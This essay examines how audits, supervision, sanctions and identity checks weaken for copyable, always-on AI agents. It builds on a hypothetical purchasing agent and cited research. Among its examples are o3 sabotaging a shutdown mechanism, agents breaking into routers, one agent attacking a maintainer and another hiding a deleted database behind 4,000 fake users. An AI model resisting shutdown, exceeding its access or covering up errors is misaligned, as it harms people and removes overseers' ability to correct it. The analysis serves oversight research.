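# Accountability and oversight of software agents that can be copied, run without pause and act unseen

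## What accountability and oversight assume about people

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions in pursuit of a goal, such as sending messages, running code or paying bills. Firms now give agents work that employees used to do, including buying supplies, answering customers and writing software. The controls on that work are audits, supervision, liability and sanctions, which were developed long before agents existed. They were designed for people, who can only be in one place at a time, work limited hours and usually act where others can see them. A firm can copy an agent in seconds and run it day and night, and much of what it does goes unseen. Only some of the old controls still work under these conditions.

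### A purchasing agent

A firm of 300 people that makes bathroom fittings might hand its routine purchasing to an agent that reads stock levels, asks suppliers for quotes, places orders and pays invoices. The agent is built on a *model*, a trained system that many agents at many firms can share. On a busy Monday, the firm might run forty *instances* of its agent at once. Each is a running copy with its own task and memory, so the instance buying brass valves has no information about the one ordering cardboard. The *vendor* is the company that hosts the model and logs the calls made to it. The firm is the *operator*, because it deploys the agent and holds the account the agent runs on. It is also the *principal*, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. If the firm instead hired a procurement service that ran the agent on the service's own account, the service would be the operator and the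 firm would still be the principal.

The OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company that deployed the agent could have required approval for purchases, the user could have done the shopping themselves, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Since any of them could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one human entity (a person, a company or another legal entity) to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that somebody has a reason to take precautions.

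### Either one without the other

Accountability exists when others can identify someone, make that person explain an action, and make them bear consequences for it. The usual scholarly definition, from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a board, a court or a regulator. The actor must explain its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. *No One to Blame* (2026) applies this definition to agents by examining when the people behind a system can be the actor in that relationship.

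Oversight, by contrast, means watching an agent's conduct with the power to correct or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides it in much the same way, into monitoring, detecting failures and intervening, and lists the authority to halt the system among the things an overseer may need. Someone who can see the agent's orders on a screen but can do nothing about them is not overseeing it.

The bathroom firm could easily have accountability without oversight. Suppose its purchasing director approved the agent, must explain its purchases to the board, and stands to lose a bonus if they go badly. On Friday evening the agent starts ordering valves with the wrong thread, and it keeps ordering them until Monday because nobody works weekends. The board knows whom to ask about the orders, but by then the firm has a warehouse full of valves it can't use.

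This arrangement seems common. Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) say that companies deploying agents find it hard to keep human oversight of every agent and decision, even though regulators want to hold those companies responsible. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a startup founder who gives a team of agents their initial instructions, then leaves them to scrape websites, search patents and draft forecasts without any human oversight. The founder is easy to find, but nobody was checking whether the scraping complied with the websites' terms.

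In the reverse case, a clerk watches every order and can cancel any of them. However, the forty instances share one login, nobody recorded who set the spending limits, and the clerk's instructions mention only duplicate orders. The clerk catches many mistakes, but when a bad two-year contract gets through, the board can't find anyone who decided on it and can explain why. The firm has oversight but lacks what *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) calls accountability assets: the sign-offs, evidence and documentation that let an organisation defend a piece of work later.

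Approving the contract may not be enough to make the clerk responsible for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a similar case, in which an agent servicing loans froze customers' accounts and a human reviewer approved the freezes. The reviewer approved about three hundred proposals a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. According to the book, the firm remains responsible despite the approvals, which are evidence that it designed its oversight badly. The book uses the researcher Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people in the reviewer's position, who take the blame for a failure they had neither the authority nor the information to prevent.

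### A body, a working day and a witness

Badge logs and signatures on purchase orders both depend on a person being one body in one place. A signature is useful because a particular person made it. That person could have declined to sign, and will still be the same person when an auditor asks about the order in March. If a badge log records a buyer at the front gate at 9:02, the buyer was not at the warehouse across town at 9:05, so a badge used in both places is evidence that someone lent it or stole it.

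The purchasing agent signs with a credential, a piece of data that lets software into an account, and forty instances can use it in the same second without anything being wrong. Technical standards for identifying agents are improving quickly. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the current standards can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority it used. Blycha and colleagues are proposing a registry to close this gap, so they have some reason to describe it as wide, but the point about credentials does not depend on the registry.

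Supervision also depends on people having limited hours and effort. The number of employees who report to one manager is the manager's span of control. Harter (2026), in *Span of Control*, an article for the polling firm Gallup, puts the US average at 12.1 in 2025, up from 10.9 the year before. A minority of very large teams raises the average; the median is five or six. Span of control indicates how much work a manager has to supervise only because each employee can do a limited amount in a day. If six buyers each place twenty orders a day, their manager has 120 orders to oversee and can read a fair sample. An agent might place 120 orders in ten minutes, but it would appear on the organisation chart as one more report, or more likely not at all.

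The effort a task takes also restrains people when no manager is around. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) makes this point about science, whose institutions "evolved around the capacities and constraints of human researchers". Each manuscript needs reviewers, and the system kept going partly because research took labour to produce and researchers had a professional norm of reviewing for others. Agents can produce scientific claims at scale, but they have no such norm and bring no matching increase in reliable scrutiny. Because nobody designed the labour of writing a paper as a control, its loss is easy to miss. Purchasing probably has similar unplanned controls. A supplier takes a request for a quote seriously partly because a buyer spent time on it, but forty instances can send requests to every valve maker in Europe in a morning.

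Fraud examiners exploit human limits more deliberately. Some firms make employees take vacations or rotate jobs, on the theory that a person who is hiding something has to keep tending it and a stand-in may notice. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 investigated cases of people defrauding their employers. Where the employer had such a policy, the median loss was $65,000 and the median fraud lasted eight months. Where it had none, the figures were $128,000 and twelve months. This correlation is fairly weak evidence that the policy itself makes the difference, because larger organisations are four times as likely as small ones to have it and also have more of every other control. Still, ACFE also lists refusal to take vacations among the warning signs associated with the largest losses, at a median of $250,000. The software purchasing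 agent never takes a vacation, but nobody would treat that as a warning sign.

Finally, people's conduct leaves witnesses and records. Colleagues overhear things, customers complain and paperwork accumulates. In the same survey, tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times the share of the next most common method, internal audit. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. And 84% of the perpetrators had shown at least one behavioural red flag, such as an unusual closeness to a vendor. The survey covers only detected frauds, so it doesn't show how many went unseen, but it is good evidence that organisations rely heavily on people noticing what others do.

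When an instance agrees a bad price with a supplier's own agent at three in the morning, no colleague is there to notice. The bad price can then be discovered only from a record, if someone kept one and someone reads it. Automated transaction monitoring, the method that carries over most directly to agents, uncovered only 3% of the frauds. That figure understates the method's value, because only about half of the organisations had proactive data monitoring, and those that did reported less than half the median loss of those that didn't.

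### The argument in general form

The purchasing examples all follow one pattern:

1. A control works on people because of some fact about people.
2. That fact does not hold for agents, or holds much more weakly.
3. Nothing else does the work that the fact used to do.
4. So the control does less to prevent or expose an agent's wrong actions than it does for a person's.

This argument has to be applied to each control separately, and it can fail at any of its premises. Some controls don't depend on any fact about people. If the firm's bank refuses every payment once the month's total reaches $200,000, it stops a human buyer and an agent alike. A cap of $5,000 on each order looks similar but is weaker. A person can get round it by splitting one large order into fifty small ones, but that is tedious and looks odd to whoever handles the invoices. An agent can split the order easily, so the cap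 relied on human effort and human witnesses, and a firm might not discover this until it had automated both the buying and the invoice handling.

Premise 3 is the most disputed, because agents also make new controls possible. Developers can build an agent that automatically records everything it does, which no employer could ask of a human buyer. Whether such records make up for the lack of a witness depends on who holds them, whether they are complete and whether anyone reads them.

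*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) makes a much stronger claim than the four-step argument above. It says that every accountability framework in history assumes that any consequential outcome has at least one identifiable agent, human or otherwise, with enough causal involvement and knowledge to bear responsibility. The paper proves, within a formal model of humans and AI systems acting together, that this assumption must fail once the systems' autonomy passes a computable threshold. The proof may be fine, but the historical premise looks too strong. People routinely answer for things they neither did nor knew about, as employers do for their employees. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend a moral version of this in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, arguing that a principal must answer for what an agent does regardless of fault, because the principal had an earlier opportunity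 to take precautions. If they are right, a principal can be accountable while knowing little about the particular act. The four-step argument doesn't need the impossibility result, since it claims only that specific controls get weaker.

### Incentives, monitoring and enforcement

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, reaches a similar conclusion from economics and the common law. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party delegates work to another who knows more about it and may want something different. The standard remedies are incentives set beforehand, monitoring during the work and enforcement afterwards. If the buyer were human, the bathroom firm would pay a bonus for savings, review the orders and dismiss the buyer for taking kickbacks.

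Incentives transfer worst, because an agent does not by default care about a bonus. A developer could perhaps train one to value its own resources, but its interests would then compete with its principal's, which is the conflict that agency law exists to manage. Kolt adds that incentives address the wrong problem, since human agents tend to cause harm through disloyalty, whereas AI agents often cause it through incompetence at an unfamiliar task. The firm does benefit in one way, because an agent with no use for money lacks the usual motive for corruption, which featured in 45% of ACFE's fraud cases. But incompetence does not explain every later case of harm by AI agents. Törnberg recounts that in July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face.

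Agents' speed and scale make them hard to monitor. Kolt, drawing on the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, adds that monitoring is circular, because people are supposed to check systems meant to do better than people. Baum and colleagues find the same difficulty with an agent that handles dozens of items of a professor's correspondence an hour. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of delegating, but a professor who looks only at overall patterns may discover a breach of confidence only after the message has been sent.

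Ordinary enforcement relies on people fearing dismissal, fines, prison or disgrace. A principal can switch an agent off, though this may be costly if the business depends on the agent. An agent that valued its own freedom would be easier to threaten, but it would also have a reason to resist being switched off. Whether the law could sanction an agent at all is a separate question.

Baum and colleagues also point to a fact about people beyond body, hours and witnesses, which is that a manager who delegates to a person can ask "do you see why this matters?" and learn something from the answer. Much of what a buyer knows about the firm (which supplier is a friend of the founder, which discount would be embarrassing to accept) comes from years of working there and from conversations like that one. An agent has not had those years, and an agreeable answer from it does not guarantee that its conduct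 will change. Controls therefore rely on more than three facts about people, and probably nobody has a complete list.

### Corporations, botnets and trading programs

This may not seem new, because corporations, botnets and trading programs have raised similar problems for decades. Corporations have no bodies. Botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under one controller, run in thousands of copies and hide. Trading programs work through the night, faster than any supervisor can follow.

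The corporation is the best of these precedents because it shows that a thing without a body can be accountable. Nobody can jail a corporation, but it has a name and address on a public register, assets that a court can seize, and directors who must turn up and explain. Premise 3 fails for corporations because of centuries of legal work. The precedent has a limit, though, because human beings are at the centre of the corporation too, as Kolt notes. A fine works because shareholders and managers feel its effects, and corporate misconduct has generally needed employees to carry it out, any of whom could refuse or tell someone. When the bathroom firm replaces its buyers with an agent, it removes some of the people who made the firm easier to hold to account.

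Automatic limits can stand in for a slow human supervisor, as they do with trading programs. An exchange knows which member firm sent an order and can halt trading within moments. This works because every order passes through one venue and the program can do only a few things, such as buy, sell and cancel. The purchasing agent, by contrast, writes emails, accepts contract terms and moves money across dozens of organisations, none of which sees everything it does.

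Botnets are a less comforting case. They were copying and concealing themselves before AI agents existed, and the people who fight them often struggle to find the controller. When investigators do find the controller, though, they have found someone who intended the harm. That may not be true of an AI agent's user, even one who is very easy to identify. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, without specifying how. The user may never have imagined, let alone wanted, what the agent went on to do.

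The objection is right that each property has appeared before and that people found substitutes for some of the missing human facts. But those substitutes may not fit an agent that has all the properties at once and chooses its own steps. Törnberg thinks accountability will have to rest on identifiable human or organisational operators, backed by records of what their agents did and which models they ran on. He offers this as a design proposal and says that how agents respond to such rules is still an empirical question. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that identifying the humans won't be enough, because agents will pursue goals in ways their principals can't predict, and that the law will need some way to hold the agents themselves accountable. Holding a corporation itself accountable is at least conceivable, because it has one name on the register and one set of assets. The purchasing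 agent has forty instances this morning and may have none tonight, so it isn't clear which of them, or how many, a court would be dealing with.

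## Copying: which agent acted, and how many there are

Before the board can ask anyone to explain a bad order, somebody has to work out which agent placed it. This is harder than identifying an employee, because an agent has several parts and an operator can copy each of them without the others. The *weights* are the numbers produced by training, which give the model its general abilities. The *instructions* are the standing text that directs a general model to act as this firm's buyer. The *memory* is what the agent has accumulated since it started, including any current conversation. The *credentials* give it access to the firm's bank account and its suppliers' ordering systems.

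An agent's weights, instructions, memory and credential are easier to separate than their human equivalents. A human buyer carries nearly all of these in one body and can't leave a duplicate behind when changing jobs. A valve maker's sales agent may run on the same weights as the purchasing agent it is negotiating with. If the purchasing firm changes model vendors over a weekend, it keeps the agent's instructions, memory and credential but replaces the weights, and its suppliers may not notice. An engineer can save the agent's memory at noon and start two instances from it, and by one o'clock only one of them has read that a supplier is going bankrupt. A thief who copies only the credential can place orders in the agent's name without having its weights, instructions or memory.

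*How to Count AIs* notes that after a split like the one at noon, it is unclear which copy counts as the original, especially if each has kept a different part of the memory. An auditor who wants to examine the agent that signed a contract therefore has to decide whether to identify it by its weights, memory or login, a choice that doesn't arise with a human signatory.

### One request, seventeen copies

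*How to Count AIs* introduces the problem with a thought experiment set in 2030. A user taps "Yes" when the Claude app offers to speed up a slow home internet connection. The app's agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, while others consult a service built on another company's model, GPT-7. A cluster of small, cheap agents built on the open-source model Qwen probes the router and surveys nearby access points. Amazon's Alexa manages the home's devices and coordinates with all these agents. Twenty minutes later, Alexa says a 60% improvement is possible and offers the technical details, which the user declines.

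Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door. The home network has been piggybacking on nearby access points, including a defence contractor's, which is a federal crime. One or more of the AI agents had found weak routers and entered default passwords. The user asks Claude to investigate, and it reports that the Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced network-mapping service that runs on AI. An agent identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had authorised one of the routings. The Qwen agents no longer exist and nobody claims the Claude agent, so it is unclear how many AI actors there were.

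Counting by model gives about four, plus whatever MeshBoost runs on. This count is easy, but it groups the household's eighteen Claudes with every other Claude in the world that morning, including build 3847.20b, which may have been working for MeshBoost or for a stranger. It may also group different brands together, since Alexa currently runs on a custom build of Claude.

Counting each instance as a separate agent gives eighteen Claudes and an unknown number of instances of other models. Most of these instances probably did something harmless on their own, such as measuring the connection speed, so this count splits up conduct that makes sense only as a whole. It also assigns blame to instances that can no longer be penalized, since any penalty for the Qwens would come months after someone shut them down.

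A prosecutor might prefer to treat everything that worked towards the same goal as one actor. The Qwens could then count as mere extensions of the Claudes, and MeshBoost's agents could be inside or outside the group, depending on their goals. But nobody can observe an agent's goals directly. Two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one, and researchers can't yet reliably read an agent's goals from its weights.

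That leaves the operators. The household holds one account, MeshBoost runs its own service, and somebody runs the unclaimed Claude. A court would probably start with these operators, but it wouldn't know who runs the unclaimed Claude. It could easily identify the user, who tapped "Yes" and went to the kitchen, but that wouldn't explain how the break-in happened or what would have prevented it.

### Thin and thick identity

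Someone who asks "which AI did it?" may be looking for a responsible human or a responsible AI, and *How to Count AIs* has a term for each. *Thin identity* links an agent's action to a responsible human or organisation, and counting by operator is an attempt to establish it. *Thick identity* separates one AI actor with stable goals from others, so that a court or regulator can aim consequences at it. Counting by shared goal is an attempt to establish thick identity.

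Thin identity is the more familiar problem, since banks already have to know who their customers are for much the same reason. It is still difficult to establish, because people will try to defeat it. In one version of the story, a single human removed the safeguards from one instance of GPT-7 and told it to build a botnet out of home networks. That instance started fifteen Qwens, which set a trap for an innocent Claude. Even honest users have some reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace, since being traced can only expose them to liability.

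The case for thick identity starts from the limits of what principals can know. When an employee commits a violent crime at work, the law can punish the employee as well as, or instead of, the employer. This is useful because the employee knew about the plan and could have dropped it without losing anything. *How to Count AIs* claims that agents will often be in the employee's position, because their goals come from training data, rewards, instructions and circumstances that no single human controls.

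Consequences only work if they fall on the right actor. The paper illustrates this with twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, nothing deters Betty. But suppose instead that both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants. Then Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and sign over her property to keep it from their victims, and the only effective policy is to punish both. The law has to treat the first pair as two actors and the second as one, even though the two pairs might look identical to an investigator.

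The firm's forty instances may resemble either pair, or neither. *How to Count AIs* cites 2025 tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added that the computer held the model's only copy and that it would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. The paper takes this to suggest that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. That seems a lot to conclude, since the new wording also made the situation sound more dramatic. If the paper is right, though, deleting one of the forty instances threatens nothing the agent values, and only a threat to all forty might deter it.

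Agents may not even have goals stable enough for anyone to draw a boundary around them. The purchasing agent's instances may share only a model and a page of instructions, in which case there is no thick identity to discover. *How to Count AIs* in effect concedes this by proposing that the law create the boundary, using companies that people own and AI agents run.

### One copy under three sets of rules

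A small simulation shows how much the answer can depend on the rules. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) set up sixteen providers that plan routes, made an exact copy of each one's planning skill, and had eight customers post sixty-four prepaid tasks. Skill was easy to copy, but computing time stayed scarce because the tasks competed for four computing slots. They ran the same scenario under three sets of rules about what a copy is.

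| | New supplier | Licensed capacity | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the copy | An independent provider | A skill the original provider licenses out | A member of the original's lineage |
| Owner of the copied skill | The copy | The original provider | The copy |
| Who owes the task | The copy | A temporary executor with no account | The whole lineage, jointly |
| Who gets paid | The copy | The original provider | Whichever member did the work |
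| Economic participants at the end | 40 | 24 | 40 |

The 40 are the providers, their copies and the customers. Under the licensing rules the copies are not counted, which leaves 24, and 64 temporary executors each handle one task without ever holding an account. In the successor version, a copy inherits its source's standing commitment but not the money in its account. Everything technical was the same in all three runs, including which planner took which task, the routes it found and the time it finished, so an engineer could not have used even a perfect record of the computation to tell who owed what to whom.

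Gurney and Morstatter ran all three sets of rules on one shared program, so the match between the runs was not a discovery. The simulation shows only that each set is coherent enough to work, and they say it has no bearing on efficiency, incentives or realism. Every task succeeded, so the simulation did not test what happens when a joint duty fails.

Under the licensing rules, the executor owes the task, but it has no money and disappears afterwards, while the payment goes to someone else. If a task went wrong, the customer would have nobody worth suing unless the rules also made the owner answer for the executor. The successor rules look better for customers because a whole lineage is responsible for each shared task, but a lineage of newly made copies might have no money either.

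So the number of agents is partly an institutional choice. The bathroom firm and its suppliers could agree to count all forty instances as one buyer, and then a promise by any of them would bind the firm. But their agreement can't determine whether two instances share a memory, or whether a fault in one is also in the others. A rule that ignores such facts may settle who pays for a bad order and still do nothing to prevent the next one.

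### Punishing something that can start again

Reputation restrains people because a name lasts and is hard to replace. DiResta's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* describes how an agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a popular charting program. When Scott Shambaugh, who maintains the project, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him as weak, defensive and insecure. Shambaugh judged the attack ineffective, but it targeted his real name, which he will have for life. The name Rathbun is now disreputable, but that does little harm to the agent's operator, who stayed hidden and could presumably run the same agent under another name right away.

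Good reputations are no more reliable. A supplier may extend credit to the purchasing agent because it has paid promptly for two years, even though the firm replaced the model last week and kept only the name and the login.

Dismissal is meant to remove a bad buyer and warn the others, but deleting an instance of a software agent may do neither. If an instance keeps ordering valves with the wrong thread because a line in its instructions is ambiguous, its replacement will read the same line and order the same valves. If the fault instead comes from a misleading email that the instance kept in memory, a restart will fix it but also destroy the best evidence of what went wrong, unless somebody saved the memory first. A firm that routinely restarts misbehaving agents could go on for months without learning why they misbehave.

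A supplier who has lost money to the agent would be sensible to blacklist its operator. Blacklisting the instance is pointless, and blacklisting the model would shut out thousands of blameless customers whose agents run on it. But the supplier has to be able to recognise the operator next time, and online services have struggled with this problem for years. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes attackers who return after a suspension with new network addresses and browser settings. AI agents reduce the manual work this takes. The paper also cites an estimate that the underground trade in accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million in 2022.

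### Correcting every copy at once

Copying also lets employers correct every agent at once, a power they have never had over people. If forty human buyers share a bad habit, the firm has to retrain each of them, and some will relapse. With forty instances, it edits one line of the instructions. A vendor can correct the model for all its customers overnight. This is a good reply to the third premise of the general argument, that nothing else can replace the missing human fact. Dismissal matters mostly because it prevents a repetition, and correcting every copy may prevent it better.

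An update that reaches every copy of an agent can also spread faults. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and validate their doubts and negative emotions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. No one could retrain a human workforce that quickly, but a human workforce also wouldn't pick up the same fault in one day. Forty human buyers seldom make the same mistake on the same morning, which is partly why a colleague can help catch mistakes. A second copy of the same agent may have the same blind spot and miss the mistake too.

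Joint correction also requires access to the copies. Anyone can download an open model like the Qwens in the thought experiment, and its developer can't update a copy on a stranger's computer. Joint correction therefore works best on agents that run on a hosted model and have an identified operator, which were already the easiest to deal with. Even a perfect correction leaves open the board's other questions of who approved the ambiguous line and who pays for the valves.

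### Rules that count heads

Some rules set a limit for each person, such as one vote in an election, one free trial per customer or four tickets per buyer. Enforcing them only requires making sure that nobody is counted twice, not judging anyone's conduct. When one party poses as many to get around such a rule, computer scientists call it a *Sybil attack*, and people call the invented participants sockpuppets.

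These attacks are older than capable agents. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. According to Adler and colleagues, bots generated nearly 18 million of the comments, using methods far cruder than today's. DiResta uses the term "Sybil collapse" for what follows when one human can run a thousand convincing agents. Agents may also create fake identities without a dishonest human behind them. DiResta describes one that deleted a company's database by mistake and then created 4,000 fake users to cover up the error.

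Many firms ask for three quotes before placing a large order, so that suppliers will compete. If one wholesaler runs three sales agents under three trading names, the buyer gets three quotes without any competition. Dishonest suppliers did this before agents existed, but it took more work, because they had to write three plausible letters and keep three stories consistent on the telephone.

When agents can be copied, rules that count something scarce work much better than rules that count heads. A company's shareholders vote by the share, so forty agents with one share between them have one vote. The bank's monthly limit on the firm's payments likewise stays the same however many instances are spending. Some head-count rules could be changed to count something scarce, for example by asking each bidder for a deposit. This would be a poor solution for public comments and elections, because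 it would give more say to people with more money.

### Personhood credentials

The best-known proposal for keeping head counts reliable is to count the people behind the accounts. Adler and colleagues define a *personhood credential* as a digital credential that lets someone show an online service that they are a real person without revealing who they are. It relies on AI systems being unable to pass for a human offline or break modern cryptography.

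A person first enrols with an issuer, such as a government office, through a process with an offline step, like appearing in person or holding a passport. The issuer checks that it has not given this person a credential before. When the person later joins a service such as a discussion forum, their device sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that shows the forum that a valid credential exists without revealing the credential. The forum sees a pseudonym that is always the same for that person on that forum and different everywhere else. It can therefore refuse a second account or enforce a suspension without learning who the person is. Even if the forum and the issuer pool their records, they can't link the person's activity across services.

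Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that no single one becomes too powerful, which means a person could hold several credentials. The credentials are therefore meant only to limit the number of fake identities, not to eliminate them. Suppose a thousand honest members of a forum vote once each. Without credentials, one operator could outvote them with 1,001 agents and a modest computing bill. If each vote required a credential from one of five issuers, the operator would need just over 200 people willing to lend all five of theirs.

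How serious an obstacle that is depends on what people charge for the use of their credentials. In August 2024 van Deventer, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, objected on a mailing list for web standards that credential holders could sell their help to AI systems, just as spammers had long paid people to solve the puzzles that keep bots out of websites. Van Deventer wondered about limiting each credential to perhaps ten uses a day. Adler and colleagues had anticipated such "authentication farms" and suggested expiry dates, regular re-checks and limits on what each credential can obtain. These measures would raise the price of a fake identity but wouldn't stop anyone from renting out a real one. That is probably enough to protect a restaurant review site but not a vote that controls millions of dollars.

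Under the proposal, a person could lend the credential to agents. An agent that admits to being an AI can still pretend to act for somebody who doesn't exist, and a borrowed credential would rule that out. It would also show when several agents share a principal, so one buyer could not send five agents to talk down a seller's price with very low offers. If the agents cause harm and the person behind them does nothing, the service could suspend the credential, and all of them would lose its backing.

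This is less than thin identity. The credential proves that some person stands behind the agent but hides which one, so a victim still has nobody to sue, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't show how many agents there are. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, objects that proof of personhood doesn't transfer to agents, which have no body and which anyone can copy at almost no cost. It suggests that uniqueness for agents might rest on a fingerprint of the model, a statement from the operator or a deposit, and finds that no current standard lets anyone count AI voters as distinct. That may not matter for most purposes, since a forum would probably have little reason to give forty instances forty votes even if it could prove how many there were.

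### How the proposal has fared

The largest attempt to put the idea into practice is World, a company that scans people's irises and gives each person one digital ID. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded it, and three of the 2024 paper's authors worked at OpenAI, though the paper endorses no particular system. In March 2026 World released AgentKit, software that lets people delegate their ID to agents. A spokesperson said in an article carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC that a service could let someone run several agents and still limit the person behind them to, for example, one free trial. That would restore the per-person quota almost exactly.

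The obstacle is low coverage. Biometric Update's *World raises $52.5M as investors back proof-of-human infrastructure for AI* reported in July 2026 that World had scanned the irises of nearly 18 million people, about 0.2% of the world's population. Companies including Zoom, DocuSign and Tinder are adding World's ID to their services. In June 2026, Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reported that World had laid off staff, retreated from most of its markets and run into trouble with regulators in countries including Spain, Brazil and Kenya.

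Low coverage weakens one of the paper's better arguments, that even a voluntary credential would be informative. Adler and colleagues expect honest principals to want their agents to carry one, so agents without one would look suspicious. This works only if honest people can easily get a credential. The paper cites an estimate that 850 million people have no official identification, and for now nearly everyone else lacks a personhood credential too, so an agent's lack of one reveals almost nothing.

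A credential is also only as reliable as its issuer. DiResta, who co-wrote the 2024 paper and still favours the idea, reports leaked audio in which the founder of another provider, Humanity Protocol, admitted to having verified only about one million of its roughly nine million "Human IDs" as human. DiResta also worries that a credential will spread beyond its original purpose, as the US Social Security number did after 1936.

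The public seems to want credentials mainly for the services where they add least. In a survey that DiResta helped to run, more than 75% of respondents said they would use a credential for financial or medical services, but only about 25% would for social media. Banks and hospitals already know who their customers are, whereas fake crowds do their damage on social media, where people value anonymity most. Sharma (2025) found a similar unease in a user study for *Verifying Humanness*, where one participant did not want "another layer of surveillance just to log into Instagram".

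Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non human accounts weighs personhood verification methods* describes a milder policy, which Reddit announced in March 2026. Permitted bots carry a label, and only accounts that behave suspiciously, for instance by posting too fast, have to show that there is a person behind them. One method Reddit favours is the passkey, a login stored on someone's phone or computer. A passkey is decent evidence that a human touched a device, but no evidence that the same human doesn't have other accounts. The check can therefore catch an unattended bot but can't support a vote, where each person must be counted only once.

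None of these schemes fits the bathroom firm very well, because they issue credentials to individual people. The firm's purchasing director could lend the agent a personal credential, but a supplier's ban would then follow the director to the next job, and the firm could switch to another employee's credential. With 300 employees, it could in principle switch 299 times. The public register of companies is a better basis for counting firms, though one owner can register several. A supplier who offers one introductory discount per customer would still have to decide whether the customer is the agent, the director, the firm or the firm's owner.

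## Continuous operation: supervision without working hours

A firm that knows exactly how many agents it has, and who answers for each, still has to catch them when they go wrong. The bathroom firm's purchasing director goes home at five on Friday, but the agent keeps ordering. People often use "always on" to cover three separate properties of such agents, each of which strains a different control. An agent can run for a long time, act very quickly, and start work that nobody asked for.

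### Long, fast and unasked

Long runs mainly make approval less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) points out that many safety controls for AI assistants judge one action at a time, whereas a run can last hours, days or even weeks. A series of acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. The purchasing agent might order 200 valves every hour, each order well within its limit, until the firm has ten years' supply. A permission can also outlast the reason for it, for example if the director approves a supplier on Monday and reads on Thursday that the supplier is under investigation.

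Very long runs were rare until recently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by a user. The median was about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest one in a thousand stretches was over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes a few months earlier. Those figures are already old, and a developer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* left an agent running from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and got three finished pieces of work.

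Speed makes live supervision harder, because nobody can intervene in a process that ends before they can read what it is doing. The Australian report *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines several failures, including oversight that becomes overloaded faster than humans can intervene.

Authorisation is less clear when an agent starts work on its own. When the director asks for 500 valves, the request shows who wanted them. But developers can give an agent a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes it to check whether anything needs doing. If the agent wakes at 4 a.m., decides that stock is low and places an order, the only authority for the order is a standing instruction that somebody may have written six months ago. So far these uses seem mostly routine. Anthropic took a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models and had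 Claude score each kind of action from 1 to 10. Routine system checks on a heartbeat scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk.

An agent can have one of these properties without the others. A thermostat starts itself and runs for years, but nobody worries about it because it can do only one thing.

### How much harm builds up

*Exposure* is the harm that accumulates between an agent's first wrong action and the moment somebody stops it. As a rough formula:

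exposure = agents × actions per hour × share harmful × cost of each × (time to detect + time to stop)

An operator larger than the bathroom firm might run 200 agents that each take 60 actions an hour, or 12,000 in total. If a fault makes 0.1% of those actions harmful, the fleet produces 12 harmful actions an hour. A fault that starts at 17:00 on Friday and continues until staff return at 09:00 on Monday lasts 64 hours and produces 768 harmful actions. If somebody stops it after ten minutes, it produces two. If each harmful action costs $150, the total is $115,200 in the first case and $300 in the second.

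The operator bought the agents for their number and speed, so it won't want to reduce either. The share of harmful actions depends largely on the model, which the vendor controls. The factor the operator can most easily change is therefore the time it takes to detect and stop a fault.

The formula assumes that harm occurs at a constant rate, which is often wrong. One bad edit to the instructions that all the instances share could raise the harmful share of actions from 0.1% to 10% overnight, and then even a ten-minute response would come after 200 harmful actions. Averaging harm across actions also obscures the rare action that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, this fleet would take 96 irreversible actions an hour, nearly all of them presumably fine.

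### Knight Capital

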